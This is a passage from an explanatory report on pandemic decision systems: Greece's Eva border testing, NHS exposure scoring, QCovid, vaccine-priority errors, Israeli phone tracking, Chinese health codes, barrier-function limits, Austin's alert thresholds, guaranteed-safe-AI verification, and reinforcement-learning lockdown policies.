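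This is good evidence that Eva used scarce tests well, but much weaker evidence about its effect on the epidemic in Greece. Nobody measured how many infections the system prevented there, and the number of infected travellers it caught is confidential. Randomly testing 18 per cent of arrivals would catch roughly 18 per cent of the infected ones. At 1.85 times that rate, Eva would have caught about a third, so around two thirds of infected travellers probably entered without a test.

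Eva automatically selected people for testing, but officials decided which countries to restrict. Eva identified candidates for a "grey list" of countries whose travellers needed a negative test before departure, and the COVID-19 task force and the prime minister's office made the final decisions, listing ten countries. Grey-listing cut non-essential travel from a country by about 39 per cent, and officials wanted to weigh that loss themselves.

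They could do so only if they understood the estimates. *Interpretable Operations Research for High-Stakes Decisions*, by Bastani, Drakopoulos and colleagues, describes a trial of gradient boosting, a standard machine-learning method, on two weeks of Eva's data. Adding one fictitious infected passenger from one country and retraining the model cut the estimate for a second, unrelated country by 81 per cent and raised that for a third by 504 per cent. The second country's estimate had been above 3 per cent, high enough for officials to discuss restrictions. The blending formula's estimates do not jump in this way when there are many groups. Its margins of error also helped to persuade officials who had thought the learning tests wasteful.

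Few systems of this kind have gone beyond simulation. *Reinforcement learning for healthcare operations management*, a review of the field, highlights Eva as an impressive nationwide deployment and notes that few of the methods it covers have been used at scale.

### How the NHS app scored a contact

Exposure-notification apps had less information than Eva, because a phone cannot detect whether its owner is infected. When two users were close together, their phones exchanged anonymous Bluetooth codes. If one of the two later tested positive and agreed to share the result, the other's phone calculated a risk score. An early British version updated the scores of a user's contacts as soon as the user reported symptoms, without waiting for a test (Briers, Charalambides and Holmes, 2020, *Risk scoring calculation for the current NHSx contact tracing app*).

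The NHS COVID-19 app, launched across England and Wales in September 2020, split each contact into windows of at most 30 minutes and scored each one:

score = proximity × duration × infectiousness

Ferretti, Wymant and colleagues (2023), in *Digital measurement of SARS-CoV-2 transmission risk from 7 million contacts*, scale the risk score so that 15 minutes at two metres from a person of standard infectiousness equals 1. On that scale, a user got a notice if any single window scored above 1.11. The score's proximity factor was constant up to one metre and then fell with the square of the distance. Its infectiousness factor was 2.5 times the standard value around the time symptoms began.

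| Contact with a person of standard infectiousness | Highest score in one window | Notice? |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes at 2 metres | 1.00 | No |
| 20 minutes at 2 metres | 1.33 | Yes |
| 5 minutes at 1 metre | 1.33 | Yes |
| 3 hours at 3 metres | 0.89 | No |

The last two rows show a weakness in the rule. Six windows of 0.89 add up to 5.3, four times the total for the five-minute chat, yet only the chat led to a notice. Ferretti and colleagues found that the chance of a reported infection rose by about 0.3 percentage points for each unit of score in a window. If this also held below the threshold, where they had no data, the three hours carried a risk of about 1.6 per cent and the chat about 0.4 per cent. They also found that total duration and total score predicted infection better than the highest single window.

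A phone estimates distance from how much the signal has weakened. According to *Risk score learning for COVID-19 contact tracing apps* (2021), the standard Google and Apple system sorted signals into four bands, each with its own weight. The NHS app used its own, finer analysis of the signal. Its score was still informative, because notified users were always at least twice as likely to report a positive test as a random adult was to test positive. *Epidemiological impacts of the NHS COVID-19 app in England and Wales* (Kendall, Tsallis and colleagues, 2023) found that they were 26 times as likely in May 2021, when the virus was rare. The ratio fell later, mainly because more people were catching the virus elsewhere.

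### Moving the threshold

A lower threshold catches more infections but also sends more uninfected people home. A delay in changing the NHS app's threshold made it possible to compare the two effects. Its managers had meant to lower the threshold at launch but did so about five weeks late, on 29 October 2020, so users who should have been warned were not, as MedCity News' *NHS Covid-19 app failed to alert users of potential exposure* reported. After the change, each reported case led to 2.9 times as many notices, and Kendall and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of infections prevented rose by a factor of 2.4 to 2.8. The additional notices were therefore slightly less useful on average than the earlier ones, but still provided most of the same benefit.

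*The epidemiological impact of the NHS COVID-19 App*, a summary by SPS, an NHS pharmacy service, gives two estimates of the cases the app averted in its first three months. The estimate from a model is 284,000. The estimate from comparing neighbouring areas with different uptake is 594,000, with a range of 317,000 to 914,000. The comparison may include cases averted for other reasons, for instance if people who installed the app were also more careful in other ways. The model depends on how much people reduced their contacts after a notification, which nobody measured well.

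Kendall and colleagues used a similar model for the whole first year and estimated that the app averted about 1 million cases and 9,600 deaths. Other plausible assumptions gave between 4,600 and 13,000 deaths averted. The app sent about 7 million notices that year, or about seven for each case averted and 730 for each death averted. Several of the researchers worked for the public agency responsible for the app, and the estimate is not based on a randomised trial. But even 4,600 deaths averted is a large benefit for software that only gave advice.

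Canada's app had a smaller effect. *The epidemiological impact of the Canadian COVID Alert app* estimates that it averted at most 10,894 infections and 101 deaths between March and July 2021 in the six provinces that used it most.

The drawback was that uninfected people isolated too. Ferretti and colleagues studied 7 million notified contacts from April 2021 to February 2022, of whom 240,000, or 3.4 per cent, reported a positive test. Total infections among adults were two to three times the recorded cases, so perhaps 7 to 10 per cent of the contacts were infected and roughly nine in ten were not.

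Half of all notified contacts lasted less than 40 minutes and three quarters less than about an hour and a half. Notifying only contacts longer than an hour would therefore have spared between half and three quarters of the people who got notices, but it would have missed the 18 per cent of detected transmissions that came from shorter contacts. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how dangerous the virus is and how many people have been vaccinated, which accuracy scores don't measure.

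Many people lost patience with isolation requests in July 2021. Restrictions had ended for most activities while cases were climbing, and the app and human contact tracers together sent more than 1.5 million requests in the peak week. Newspapers called it the "pingdemic". The number of phones with contact tracing switched on fell from 13.9 million in late June to 10.6 million in late September, possibly because of the notices and the hostile coverage. The app could detect a contact only if both phones had tracing switched on, so this 24 per cent fall in phones would have cut detectable contacts by about 42 per cent if users mixed at random.

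The government first shortened the period the app searched for contacts of infected people without symptoms from five days to two, leaving the threshold unchanged. The health secretary, Sajid Javid, said the aim was to reduce disruption while "protecting those most at risk", Caterer Licensee reported. From 16 August, many vaccinated contacts were advised to take a test instead of isolating. Ferretti and colleagues calculate that giving people with intermediate exposure a milder "amber" notice of this kind, followed by a test, could cut social and economic costs by 30 to 50 per cent for a similar effect on the epidemic. A second threshold eases the trade-off because people wrongly flagged in the middle range have to take a test instead of losing a week's wages.

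Many people could not afford to follow advice to stay home. Moss and Metcalf (2020), in *High Tech, High Risk*, point out that a notice is useful to someone who can work from home but much less useful to someone who will lose their job by staying home. Sick pay would have helped those workers in a way that a more accurate score could not.

### Choosing whom to protect first

In February 2021, England used the QCovid prediction model to extend its list of people advised to "shield", or stay at home as much as possible. QCovid was one of the few models that Wynants and colleagues had judged sound. Software applied it to patients' records and added up to 1.7 million people whose estimated risk of catching COVID-19 and dying was above a cut-off. About 800,000 of them had not yet been offered a vaccine and were given priority for one. Doctors could remove patients from the list, which mattered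 because records go out of date. For example, diabetes that had ended with a pregnancy could still raise a woman's score.

QCovid's ranking of patients was well tested, but its predicted risks were based on the first wave and depended on how much virus was circulating. A good ranking was enough to decide who should get a vaccine first. Using the list to advise people to stay at home for weeks required evidence that doing so made them safer, which the ranking couldn't provide.

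In December 2020, Stanford's hospital in California ranked staff for its first vaccines using a formula based on much less data, with set rules and no machine learning. Lünich and Kieslich (2021), in *Using automated decision-making (ADM) to allocate COVID-19 vaccinations*, summarise reports that the formula favoured the oldest and youngest employees and ignored contact with COVID-19 patients. Most front-line staff are between those ages, so administrators and doctors working from home ranked above them. Only seven of about 1,300 resident doctors, who treat patients while they train, were among the first 5,000 people chosen. The residents protested, and the hospital apologised and revised the plan.

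Bavaria made a similar mistake. Its appointment software ranked people by age, but the top-priority group also included younger people, such as medical staff. The software assigned each of them a random age between 80 and 100, while older people kept their real ages. If each whole-number age was equally likely, a young nurse had a 95 per cent chance of outranking an 80-year-old and a 71 per cent chance of outranking an 85-year-old. Few 80-year-olds got appointments, and staff had to contact them manually.

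A clerk could have found both errors in an afternoon by scoring a list of invented patients or employees and checking who ranked highest. Neither error was caused by a new virus or an opaque model.

In March and April 2021, while vaccines were still rationed in Germany, Lünich and Kieslich surveyed 1,602 people there about such decisions. On a scale from 1 to 5, respondents rated the use of software to distribute vaccines at 2.88 on average, which is close to neutral. Those who trusted AI more were more favourable.

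Each respondent then read about one of four vaccination plans, which gave priority to either teachers or prisoners and came from either software or Germany's expert vaccine commission. Plans that put prisoners first scored 0.66 points lower for legitimacy. Trust in the plan's source, whether software or commission, did not reduce this effect. The plans were hypothetical, but the result fits what happened at Stanford, where staff objected to who got the vaccine. Even when a system is trustworthy, the public may still need to debate whom it should favour.

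### Orders that people could not ignore

Israel's domestic security service, the Shin Bet, already had access to the country's mobile phone location data for counter-terrorism. In March 2020 the government let the agency use the data to find people who had been near someone infected, and the health ministry then texted those people orders to isolate. Location data are less precise than Bluetooth and can't distinguish two people in the same room from two people on either side of a wall.

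The state comptroller, who audits the government, reported that autumn that 3.5 per cent of the people found in this way were infected, compared with 24 per cent of those found by human investigators. The comparison puts phone tracking at somewhat of a disadvantage, because investigators ask first about family and close friends. The NHS app had almost the same rate of reported infection, 3.4 per cent, in a later period with different testing. The two systems differed most in their consequences. An app user could ignore the advice and remain anonymous, whereas an Israeli who broke isolation risked a fine.

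Thousands of Israelis had their isolation orders cancelled on appeal. But when orders surged in July 2020, callers struggled to reach the ministry's hotline, and an appeal against two weeks of isolation does little good if the answer takes ten days. The Supreme Court ruled in April 2020 that the government needed a law to continue the programme, and in March 2021 it restricted routine tracking to infected people who did not cooperate with investigators.

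Chinese cities began to use health codes in February 2020. An app assigned each person a colour based on their travel, contacts, test results and own statements. Green let the holder enter shops, trains and offices, while yellow or red meant staying at home or going into quarantine. The rules varied between cities, and residents often could not find out why their colour had changed. The codes' effect on infections is hard to separate from that of mass testing, closed borders and lockdowns, which China used at the same time.

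In June 2022, people who had lost access to their savings at several rural banks in Henan province planned to protest in its capital, Zhengzhou. Their health codes turned red, although many of them were nowhere near an outbreak. The city's disciplinary body found that officials had ordered red codes for 1,317 depositors, and it punished five of the officials. People had overridden the software; it had not miscalculated anyone's risk of infection. Guards and ticket inspectors enforced these red codes as they would have enforced any others.

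### Why some systems did better

Accuracy explains little of the difference between these cases. Eva's tests were negative for more than 99 travellers in 100, but hardly anyone would call it a failure, because a negative result settled the traveller's case within two days and gave the designers a correct answer to learn from. Isolation without a test has neither benefit. Until the spring of 2021, people in England and Wales who were notified by the app but had no symptoms could not get a free laboratory test, so they completed their isolation and the app's managers learned little about whether it had been necessary.

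Limits on what data the systems collected protected people best. Eva's designers left occupation off the form because they thought it too intrusive, and the NHS app did not collect its users' names, so an official could not have used it to confine a particular person. Anonymous data are also one reason the range of estimates of deaths averted is so wide. The Chinese codes were tied to identity and checked at every door, so they needed much stronger outside control than they had.

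Letting a person override the result is not enough either. Doctors used that power to correct QCovid's list, but officials in Zhengzhou used it to stop a protest by bank depositors. The doctors could change the advice only for their own patients, who could ask why. The depositors had no such recourse, and the city investigated after they posted their red codes online.

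## Can it be proved that a policy keeps an epidemic within hospital capacity?

In 2020, governments closed schools, shops and restaurants partly to stop hospitals from running out of beds. Control engineers saw that this resembled the problems they solve when designing thermostats and autopilots. A thermostat measures the temperature and adjusts the heating, without needing a weather forecast. A government could likewise measure infections and adjust its restrictions. Ames, Molnár and colleagues (2020), in *Safety-Critical Control of Active Interventions for COVID-19 Mitigation*, used a tool called a control barrier function to prove that adjusting restrictions this way would ensure that infections never exceed a chosen limit in a model of the epidemic.

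### Slowing down before the limit

Let I be the number of infected people and L the limit. Under the rule, infections may grow by at most α(L − I) a day, where α sets how quickly they may approach the limit. If L is 10,000, α is 0.05 and 8,000 people are infected, infections may grow by at most 100 today. At 9,000 they may grow by at most 50, and at 10,000 they may not grow at all.

The limit holds because infections can use up at most 5 per cent of the remaining gap each day. A gap of 2,000 is still at least 429 after 30 days, and it never reaches zero. In continuous time, the gap after t days is at least the starting gap multiplied by exp(−αt), which is always positive.

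To follow the rule, a government has to know how strict its restrictions must be. The compartmental model from the start of the report gives the answer once it includes a restriction of strength u, which runs from 0 (no restriction) to 1 (no transmission):

daily change in I = (1 − u) × βSI/N − γI

As before, S is the number of people in the population N who can still catch the disease, β is the daily rate of transmission without restrictions or immunity, and γ is the daily rate of recovery. Requiring the daily change to be no more than α(L − I) and solving for u gives:

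u ≥ 1 − [γI + α(L − I)] / (βSI/N)

Molnár, Singletary and colleagues (2020), in *Safety-Critical Control of Compartmental Epidemiological Models with Measurement Delays*, derive this version, while Ames and colleagues print the special case in which α equals γ. Suppose a city has a million people, of whom 900,000 are susceptible, with β = 0.3, γ = 0.1 and 8,000 infected:

new infections without restrictions = 0.3 × 900,000 × 8,000 / 1,000,000 = 2,160

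recoveries = 0.1 × 8,000 = 800

permitted growth = 0.05 × 2,000 = 100

u ≥ 1 − 900/2,160 ≈ 0.58

The city must therefore cut transmission by at least 58 per cent. Below about 2,270 infections it needs no restrictions, and at the limit it must cut transmission by 63 per cent.

The government uses the smallest u that satisfies the rule, so the restrictions are never stricter than the rule requires that day. They can still last a long time. With infections at the limit, 1,000 people a day catch the disease and 1,000 recover. The city can lift all restrictions only when two thirds of its people are immune, which takes about 570 days. The rule keeps infections within hospital capacity, but without a vaccine most of the city still catches the disease.

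Ames and colleagues derived similar rules for hospital patients and deaths and simulated them with American data up to 30 May 2020. They concluded that Michigan could relax its restrictions fairly quickly, but Texas should tighten them. In their simulations, California and Texas had more than twice as many deaths if they phased out restrictions at a steady pace instead of following the rule.

### A valid proof with a false premise

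Suppose a more contagious variant raises β to 0.45, but the health department still calculates with 0.3. New infections are then 1.5 times what the department intended:

daily change in I = 1.5 × [γI + α(L − I)] − γI = 750 − 0.025 × I

Infections pass the limit on the fourth day. With S held fixed, they settle at 30,000, three times the proven limit. By then the formula has raised u to 0.75. The same cut at the start would have held infections at 8,000.

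The proof is still valid. It shows that infections stay below 10,000 if β is 0.3, and β is no longer 0.3.

Imperfect compliance has a similar effect. Even if β is 0.3, infections pass the limit within six days if people reduce transmission by only 80 per cent as much as the government intends. Infections would then climb slowly towards 67,000 if S stayed fixed, but growing immunity would stop the rise before they reached that level.

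Late data are a problem even when the model is right. Ames and colleagues estimated that American case data lagged about ten days behind infections. In mid-March 2020 the official count was a few thousand, but they estimated that the true number was above 100,000. In the example, restrictions begin when the count reaches 2,270. If infections are growing by 17 per cent a day and the count is ten days old, almost 11,000 people are infected by then.

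The choice of α cannot solve both problems.

| α | Infections at which restrictions begin | True infections at that point if data are ten days old | Where infections settle if β is really 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 560 | 2,700 | Nowhere: they grow until the virus runs short of people to infect |
| 0.05 | 2,270 | 10,900 | 30,000 |
| 0.10 | 3,700 | 17,800 | 15,000 |

A small α makes restrictions start early, which allows for delays in the data, but it also makes them tighten too little once infections pass the limit. Molnár and colleagues set α to a tenth of γ in their main simulation. With that setting, infections never settle if the true β is more than about 11 per cent above the assumed value.

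The data may not show which model is right. Ames and colleagues fitted the American data well with an effective population anywhere between 7.5 million and 330 million. They chose 7.5 million for their simplest model, which predicted that the country could lift all restrictions by mid-July 2020. They blamed this prediction on the model's simplicity and the population figure. The necessary duration of restrictions is roughly proportional to the effective population, so two models that fit the spring data equally well could give durations that differ by a factor of about 44, even though the proof for each would be valid.

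### Margins for error, and what they cost

Engineers can account for some of these errors in the proof. To deal with late data, Molnár and colleagues take the latest count, use the model to predict how many people are infected today, and set restrictions for that number. If the prediction is perfect, the original limit holds. Otherwise, they can prove a higher limit that depends on the size of the error. If prediction errors make the restriction too weak by up to 0.05, the limit in the example rises from 10,000 to about 13,700. A city that must stay within 10,000 would have to aim for 7,300. In their simulations, Molnár and colleagues assumed that the delay and the other parameters were known exactly, so the prediction was perfect.

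Samadi, Butler and Paré (2026), in *Robust Safety-Critical Control of Networked SIR Dynamics*, add a margin for noisy counts and an uncertain model. They simulated three linked populations in which the authorities speed up recovery, for instance through faster isolation and treatment, instead of reducing contacts. With random noise, the ordinary barrier rule sometimes broke the limits, but two rules with margins kept all three populations within them. One used a constant margin, while the other used a larger margin when few people were infected, because small counts have larger relative errors. The second rule took 47 per cent more total effort than the first. Both used all the effort available in two of the three populations, so a slightly larger outbreak might have pushed infections above the limits. The limits were also far from any real hospital's capacity, because they allowed 35 to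 45 per cent of people to be infected at once.

Another approach is model predictive control, in which a computer simulates the coming weeks, finds the best plan, carries out its first step and plans again with new data. A robust version chooses a plan that works for every value of the uncertain quantities within a stated range. *Robust and optimal predictive control of the COVID-19 outbreak* (2020) applies this to Germany, allowing for inaccurate measurements and uncertainty about how much restrictions affect transmission. *Designing Social Distancing Policies for the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2022) also considers scenarios for how closely people follow each restriction.

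A safety margin can make restrictions last much longer. Suppose the city in the example wants a guarantee that holds for any β from 0.3 to 0.45. It has to calculate with 0.45, so at 8,000 infections it cuts transmission by 72 per cent instead of 58. If β turns out to be 0.3, infections settle at 5,000, half the limit. Holding them steady takes the same 63 per cent cut at 5,000 as at 10,000, but the city builds up immunity half as fast. Without a vaccine, its restrictions last more than three years instead of 19 months.

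If a vaccine arrives within a year, the margin adds much less to the burden of restrictions. They start about three days earlier and are stricter at first, but after that they are about as strict as they would be without the margin. The German study also concludes that strict early measures are less of a burden in the long run than opening too soon and closing again. A wide margin is therefore easier to justify for a government that expects a vaccine than for one that is waiting for immunity.

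### The thresholds in Austin

No government is known to have used a barrier function to set its restrictions, but Austin, Texas, used a simpler rule that researchers derived from simulations. The rule had to use a number that hospitals could report quickly and reliably. Galante, Ravazzi and colleagues (2022), in *Planning interventions in a controlled pandemic*, point out that hospital data are less noisy than infection counts but arrive later, which can make control unstable. Austin's researchers chose daily hospital admissions, which rise before the wards fill up and depend less than infection counts on how many people get tested.

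*Timing social distancing to avert unmanageable COVID-19 hospital surges* (Duque, Morton and colleagues, 2020) looked for the best time to order a lockdown. The study, requested by the city's mayor and the county judge, assumed that a lockdown would cut transmission by 90 per cent and that milder measures would cut it by 40 per cent. The best rule started a lockdown when the seven-day average of daily hospital admissions passed 80, or 215 from October 2020. It ended the lockdown when the average had fallen below that threshold and COVID-19 patients filled less than 60 per cent of the 3,240 available beds.

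Under this rule, the city spent an average of 135 days in lockdown up to September 2021, and admissions did not exceed hospital capacity in any of 300 simulations. By the 3/n rule, the chance of exceeding capacity is therefore below about 1 per cent, if the model is right. A more cautious trigger of 50 admissions a day would also have protected the hospitals, but added more than 150 days of lockdown.

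The rule did not aim to minimise deaths, and it led to about 2,900, compared with 81 under a lockdown lasting until September 2021. It also relied on people at high risk cutting their exposure by 95 per cent. If they cut it by only 80 per cent, even the best triggers for that case led to about 350 days of lockdown and 6,500 deaths.

Yang, Sürer and colleagues (2021), in *Design of COVID-19 staged alert systems to ensure healthcare capacity*, extended the rule to four stages, from blue to red. Because intensive-care beds were likely to run out before ordinary ones, the researchers looked for thresholds that gave at least a 95 per cent chance of staying within 331 intensive-care beds, with the least social and economic disruption. The yellow, orange and red stages began at 10, 20 and 120 admissions a day. The researchers chose these thresholds using 300 simulations, then tested them and other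 policies on another 300.

| Policy, as simulated for Austin | Red stage begins at | Median days in red | Chance of exceeding intensive-care capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four stages, designed for intensive-care beds | 120 admissions a day | 14 | 2.7% |
| Two stages, designed for intensive-care beds | 90 admissions a day | 65 | 1.7% |
| Four stages, designed for all hospital beds | 200 admissions a day | 0 | 20% |
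| France's thresholds | 60% of intensive-care beds filled by COVID-19 patients | 39 | 38% |
| Thresholds from Harvard's Global Health Institute | 25 new cases a day per 100,000 people | 42 | 0% |

France's thresholds did worse than the first policy on both counts. By the time COVID-19 patients fill 60 per cent of intensive-care beds, many people who will need the remaining beds are already infected, so a lockdown starts too late and has to last longer. The Harvard thresholds were the safest, but they required 28 more days in the red stage. Choosing the right limit also matters a great deal, because the policy designed for all hospital beds often ran out of intensive-care beds while ordinary ones were still free.

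This guarantee is statistical, and all 600 simulations supporting it came from the same model. Testing the thresholds on new simulations from that model therefore could not reveal an error in the model itself.

### What happened in use

Austin introduced the alert system in May 2020. In October, hospitals reduced their estimate of intensive-care capacity for COVID-19 patients from 331 beds to 200 because they were short of staff and had more patients with other illnesses. The researchers recalculated the thresholds, and the city adopted lower ones for the orange and red stages. It entered the red stage on 23 December. The number of COVID-19 patients in intensive care peaked just below 200 on 12 January 2021.

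Yang and colleagues add that the county had 73 COVID-19 deaths per 100,000 people by March 2021, compared with 161 statewide. The city also spent fewer days under state-ordered limits on surgery and businesses that winter than any other part of Texas. These comparisons are encouraging, but they can't isolate the effect of the thresholds, because Austin differs from the rest of Texas in other ways. Staying just below capacity in one winter is also weak evidence for a 95 per cent guarantee.

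The next large wave exceeded the limit. Average admissions rose from 9 a day on 4 July 2021 to 67 on 4 August as the Delta variant spread, according to a press release from the City of Austin. By then the red stage, now called Stage 5, began at 50 admissions a day. The county reached that number at the end of July, but officials did not announce the move to Stage 5 until early August, according to Community Impact's *Austin-Travis County officially moves to Stage 5 coronavirus risk* (2021). On 17 September, hospitals had 223 COVID-19 patients in intensive care and enough staff for 200, according to Community Impact's *Austin ICUs remain crowded with COVID-19 patients, delaying some critical care* (2021). Earlier that week, more than 20 people in surrounding counties were waiting for a transfer to Austin, most of them with other emergencies such as strokes and heart attacks.

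A single breach doesn't refute a 95 per cent guarantee, which allows one failure in 20, but several of the guarantee's premises had failed by then. Yang and colleagues had estimated that the red stage (Stage 5) cut transmission by 78 per cent, using data that included a stay-at-home order. In August 2021, that stage consisted of recommendations, such as wearing a mask and, for unvaccinated people, staying at home. TribLive's *Austin in 'dire' situation with rise in covid-19 hospitalizations, officials warn* reported that a state order restricted local mask mandates, so the city could not easily have gone further. Patients with Delta also stayed longer in intensive care, so the beds remained full for weeks after admissions peaked on 11 August. The limit had also fallen from the original design's 331 beds, which would easily have held the 223 patients.

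Yang and colleagues had named most of these dangers in June 2021. They warned that the policy might fail if people were less careful than assumed, and that capacity could shrink unexpectedly. They had also checked the model's assumptions every week. A city can learn from such checks that a threshold is out of date and still lack the legal power to close restaurants.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Some AI researchers want guarantees of this kind for far more complex systems, including ones that learn their policies by trial and error. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by Dalrymple and colleagues, proposes that such systems come with a quantitative guarantee built from three components. The epidemic examples have counterparts to all three, although their designers did not use the paper's terms.

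| Component | Purpose | Barrier function | Austin |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | Describes how the surroundings respond to the system's actions | Epidemic equations with β = 0.3 | Simulation of infections and hospital stays |
| Safety specification | Defines what must not happen | More than 10,000 people infected at once | More intensive-care patients than beds |
| Verifier | Checks the system against the specification within the world model | Proof that the gap never closes | 300 simulations, at least 95 per cent within capacity |

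The verifier may produce a proof or a reliable upper bound on the probability of harm. In a pandemic, an AI system might propose a detailed plan for schools, travel and vaccines, and the verifier would reject it if the bound was too high. Ministers could use a plan that passed without understanding how the system found it, as long as they trusted the world model, the specification and the verifier.

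The British government's research agency ARIA is funding work on this idea through its Safeguarded AI programme, which aims to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that uses scientific models and mathematical proofs to reduce the risks of other AI systems. An ARIA procurement notice listed infectious disease epidemiology among the applications under consideration, along with energy systems, weather prediction and robots. For a later call for applications, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* gave energy networks, clinical trials and telecommunications as examples. ARIA has also funded theoretical work on methods for analysing programs that involve probabilities, which a verifier for epidemic policies would need.

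The main objection is that nobody can model societies and living things well enough for a proof about the model to be very informative about a real epidemic. The physical laws that govern an aircraft don't change, but viruses mutate and people change their behaviour in response to the news. In Austin, the virus, the number of staffed beds and the force of the restrictions all changed within about a year. A proof could also do harm if officials trusted it and kept fewer beds in reserve.

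Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model need not be complete. How much detail it needs depends on the specification and on how people will use the system. To protect hospital capacity, a model only has to give an upper bound on how fast admissions can grow, without predicting who infects whom. Where the facts are uncertain, the model should allow for more than is likely to happen, and the verifier can check a plan against a set of models instead of one.

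This reply works for quantities that are uncertain but have a plausible range, such as β. As calculated above, covering values up to 0.45 could double the length of the restrictions. If the range extends high enough, no policy passes. If the strictest measures cut transmission by 78 per cent, as Yang and colleagues estimated, they cannot stop infections from growing in the example city once β exceeds about 0.5. A verifier that rejected every plan for that reason would still be useful, because ministers would learn in advance that they need more beds and nurses.

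The reply is weaker against changes that the modellers did not think of, or that make the guarantee impossible once the model includes them. A cautious model of Austin could have allowed for a state order that limited the city to making recommendations, but then probably no threshold would have met the guarantee.

A guarantee covering a shorter period would be easier to defend. Many of the people who will need intensive care in the next two weeks are already infected, so the range of possible outcomes is much narrower over two weeks than over a year. The assumptions behind the American COVID-19 scenarios stayed close to reality for 22 weeks on average. A city could set its guarantee to expire well before then, and renew it only after checking how fast the virus is spreading, how many beds have staff and whether people are following the rules.

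## Can a learning system be trusted to choose restrictions?

The researchers in Austin decided in advance that the city's rule would consist of thresholds, and used simulations to choose the threshold values. Reinforcement learning leaves more of the rule to a computer. A program tries out restrictions in a simulated epidemic and gradually develops a policy, which in this field means a rule that assigns an action to every situation.

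Arango and Pelov (2020), in *COVID-19 Pandemic Cyclic Lockdown Optimization Using Reinforcement Learning*, describe a simple case, an imaginary region of 20 million people. Each day the program observes the state, which here is the number of infected people, and takes one of two actions, locking the region down or opening it. The reward is a daily score that is lower on lockdown days and when the number of intensive-care patients exceeds a limit by more than a small margin. They train the program in a simulator because trial and error on a real epidemic would be neither safe nor realistic. The simulator is a compartmental model that calculates the next day's state from the current state and action.

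A program trained in a simulator cannot learn anything about lockdowns that its designers did not put into the simulator. In one of Arango and Pelov's examples, Rt is 1.5 when the region is open and 0.7 when it is closed. To keep infections level in the long run, the region has to be closed a little over half the time. If a real lockdown brought Rt down only to 0.9, the region would have to be closed about four fifths of the time, and more training in the simulator would not reveal the mistake.

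### What researchers have built

Later in 2020, researchers built more elaborate versions. *Reinforcement Learning for Optimization of COVID-19 Mitigation Policies* (Kompella, Capobianco and colleagues, 2020) simulates individual people who meet at particular places, and looks for policies that limit economic damage without overwhelming hospitals. *EpidemiOptim* (Colas, Rouillon and colleagues, 2020) presents a toolbox for combining any epidemic model with any learning method. In its example, the system chooses each week whether to lock down the Paris region, and its choices are scored by deaths and lost economic output.

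Colas and colleagues found that the cost of policies depended heavily on the learning method, even with the same epidemic model. Among policies with fewer than 1,000 deaths, those from a neural network trained by reinforcement learning cost about €20 billion less than those from an evolutionary algorithm, which breeds new policies from the best earlier ones. Among policies with more than 25,000 deaths, the evolutionary algorithm's were €10 to 15 billion cheaper. A minister who saw the results of only one method could therefore have chosen a policy that cost billions more than necessary.

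Learning systems are attractive because the number of possible plans is enormous. Mai, Gupta and colleagues (2023) point out in *Planning Multiple Epidemic Interventions with Reinforcement Learning* that three yes-or-no measures, reviewed weekly for a year, allow 8⁵² plans, or about 10⁴⁷. The better of their two programs outperformed handmade plans in all six test settings, but the researchers assumed that the disease's transmission and recovery rates were known.

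In *Empowering Epidemic Response*, Liu, Liu and Liu (2026) review 19 studies of reinforcement learning for infectious disease control. They find the results hard to compare because nearly every team built its own simulator with its own measures and costs. Eva, the Greek border-testing system, is the only system they describe as working in a real epidemic. No government is known to have set its restrictions with a learned policy. Unpublished use is possible, since Mai and colleagues worked with a public health body they could not name under a non-disclosure agreement, but they do not report that it adopted any of their plans.

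### Replaying 300 days in England

*On a Reinforcement Learning Methodology for Epidemic Control, with application to COVID-19* (Iannucci, Barmpounakis and colleagues, 2025) compares learned policies with what the British government did. The 300-day test begins in August 2020. Every ten days, a controller chooses one of four levels of restriction: no restrictions, mild closures such as a limit of six people per gathering, a partial lockdown with working from home, or a full lockdown.

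The compartmental model has 14 groups, including vaccinated people and intensive-care patients, and a separate transmission rate for each level of restriction. Nobody knows these rates exactly, so the program keeps 500 candidate sets of them. It starts with estimates from data for March to August 2020. As new intensive-care figures arrive, it gives more weight to the sets that predicted them well.

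One controller uses three thresholds, like Austin's alert system. It orders mild closures when the number of intensive-care patients exceeds the first threshold, and stricter closures at each higher threshold, up to full lockdown. To choose the thresholds, it simulates the next 100 days under many combinations and uses the combination with the best average score.

The other controller uses Q-learning, a standard method that stores its estimates in a table. It divides the number of intensive-care patients into 200 bands and estimates the long-term score of each of the four levels in each band. After every simulated ten-day block it corrects one entry:

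new value = old value + α × (score + γ × best next value − old value)

Here α sets the size of the correction and γ reduces the weight of later scores. Suppose the entry for full lockdown with 2,000 patients is −50,000, the block scores −28,800, and the best entry for the band the epidemic moves into is −30,000. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.95, the entry falls to −50,730, so lockdown now looks slightly worse in the band that includes 2,000 patients. The program repeats this update in about two million simulated futures before each decision, then picks the level with the highest value.

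Iannucci and colleagues also tried letting the controller learn only from the epidemic as it unfolded. It reacted late and did worse than the government. The table has 800 entries and the controller made only 30 decisions, so it never tried most of them.

The score subtracts one point a day for each intensive-care patient, plus a penalty for restrictions that grows the longer they last. It also subtracts a very large penalty if the number of intensive-care patients exceeds 5,000. This discourages a breach but, unlike a proved limit, does not rule one out. Iannucci and colleagues tried weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 for the restriction penalty. The table shows this penalty at the lowest weight, as the number of intensive-care patients that would lower the day's score by the same amount.

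| Level | First day | Tenth day | Thirtieth day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild closures | 7 | 24 | 34 |
| Partial lockdown | 40 | 400 | 1,200 |
| Full lockdown | 160 | 1,600 | 4,800 |

Iannucci and colleagues report that both controllers substantially reduced the intensive-care load compared with the real epidemic, but they show the reduction in graphs and give no percentage. At the lowest weight, both controllers also scored better overall than the government. At the higher weights, they avoided strict measures and accepted more patients, and the Q-learning controller scored better than the threshold one. Iannucci and colleagues interpret the results as advice to impose restrictions slightly earlier and relax strict ones somewhat earlier.

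The second half of this advice may partly reflect the score's design. The daily penalty for a lockdown rises with each consecutive day and returns to its starting level after a break. At the lowest weight, a 30-day lockdown adds 74,400 points, while three ten-day lockdowns with breaks between them add 26,400 in total. A ten-day break would probably not undo the damage to a family that has lost its income.

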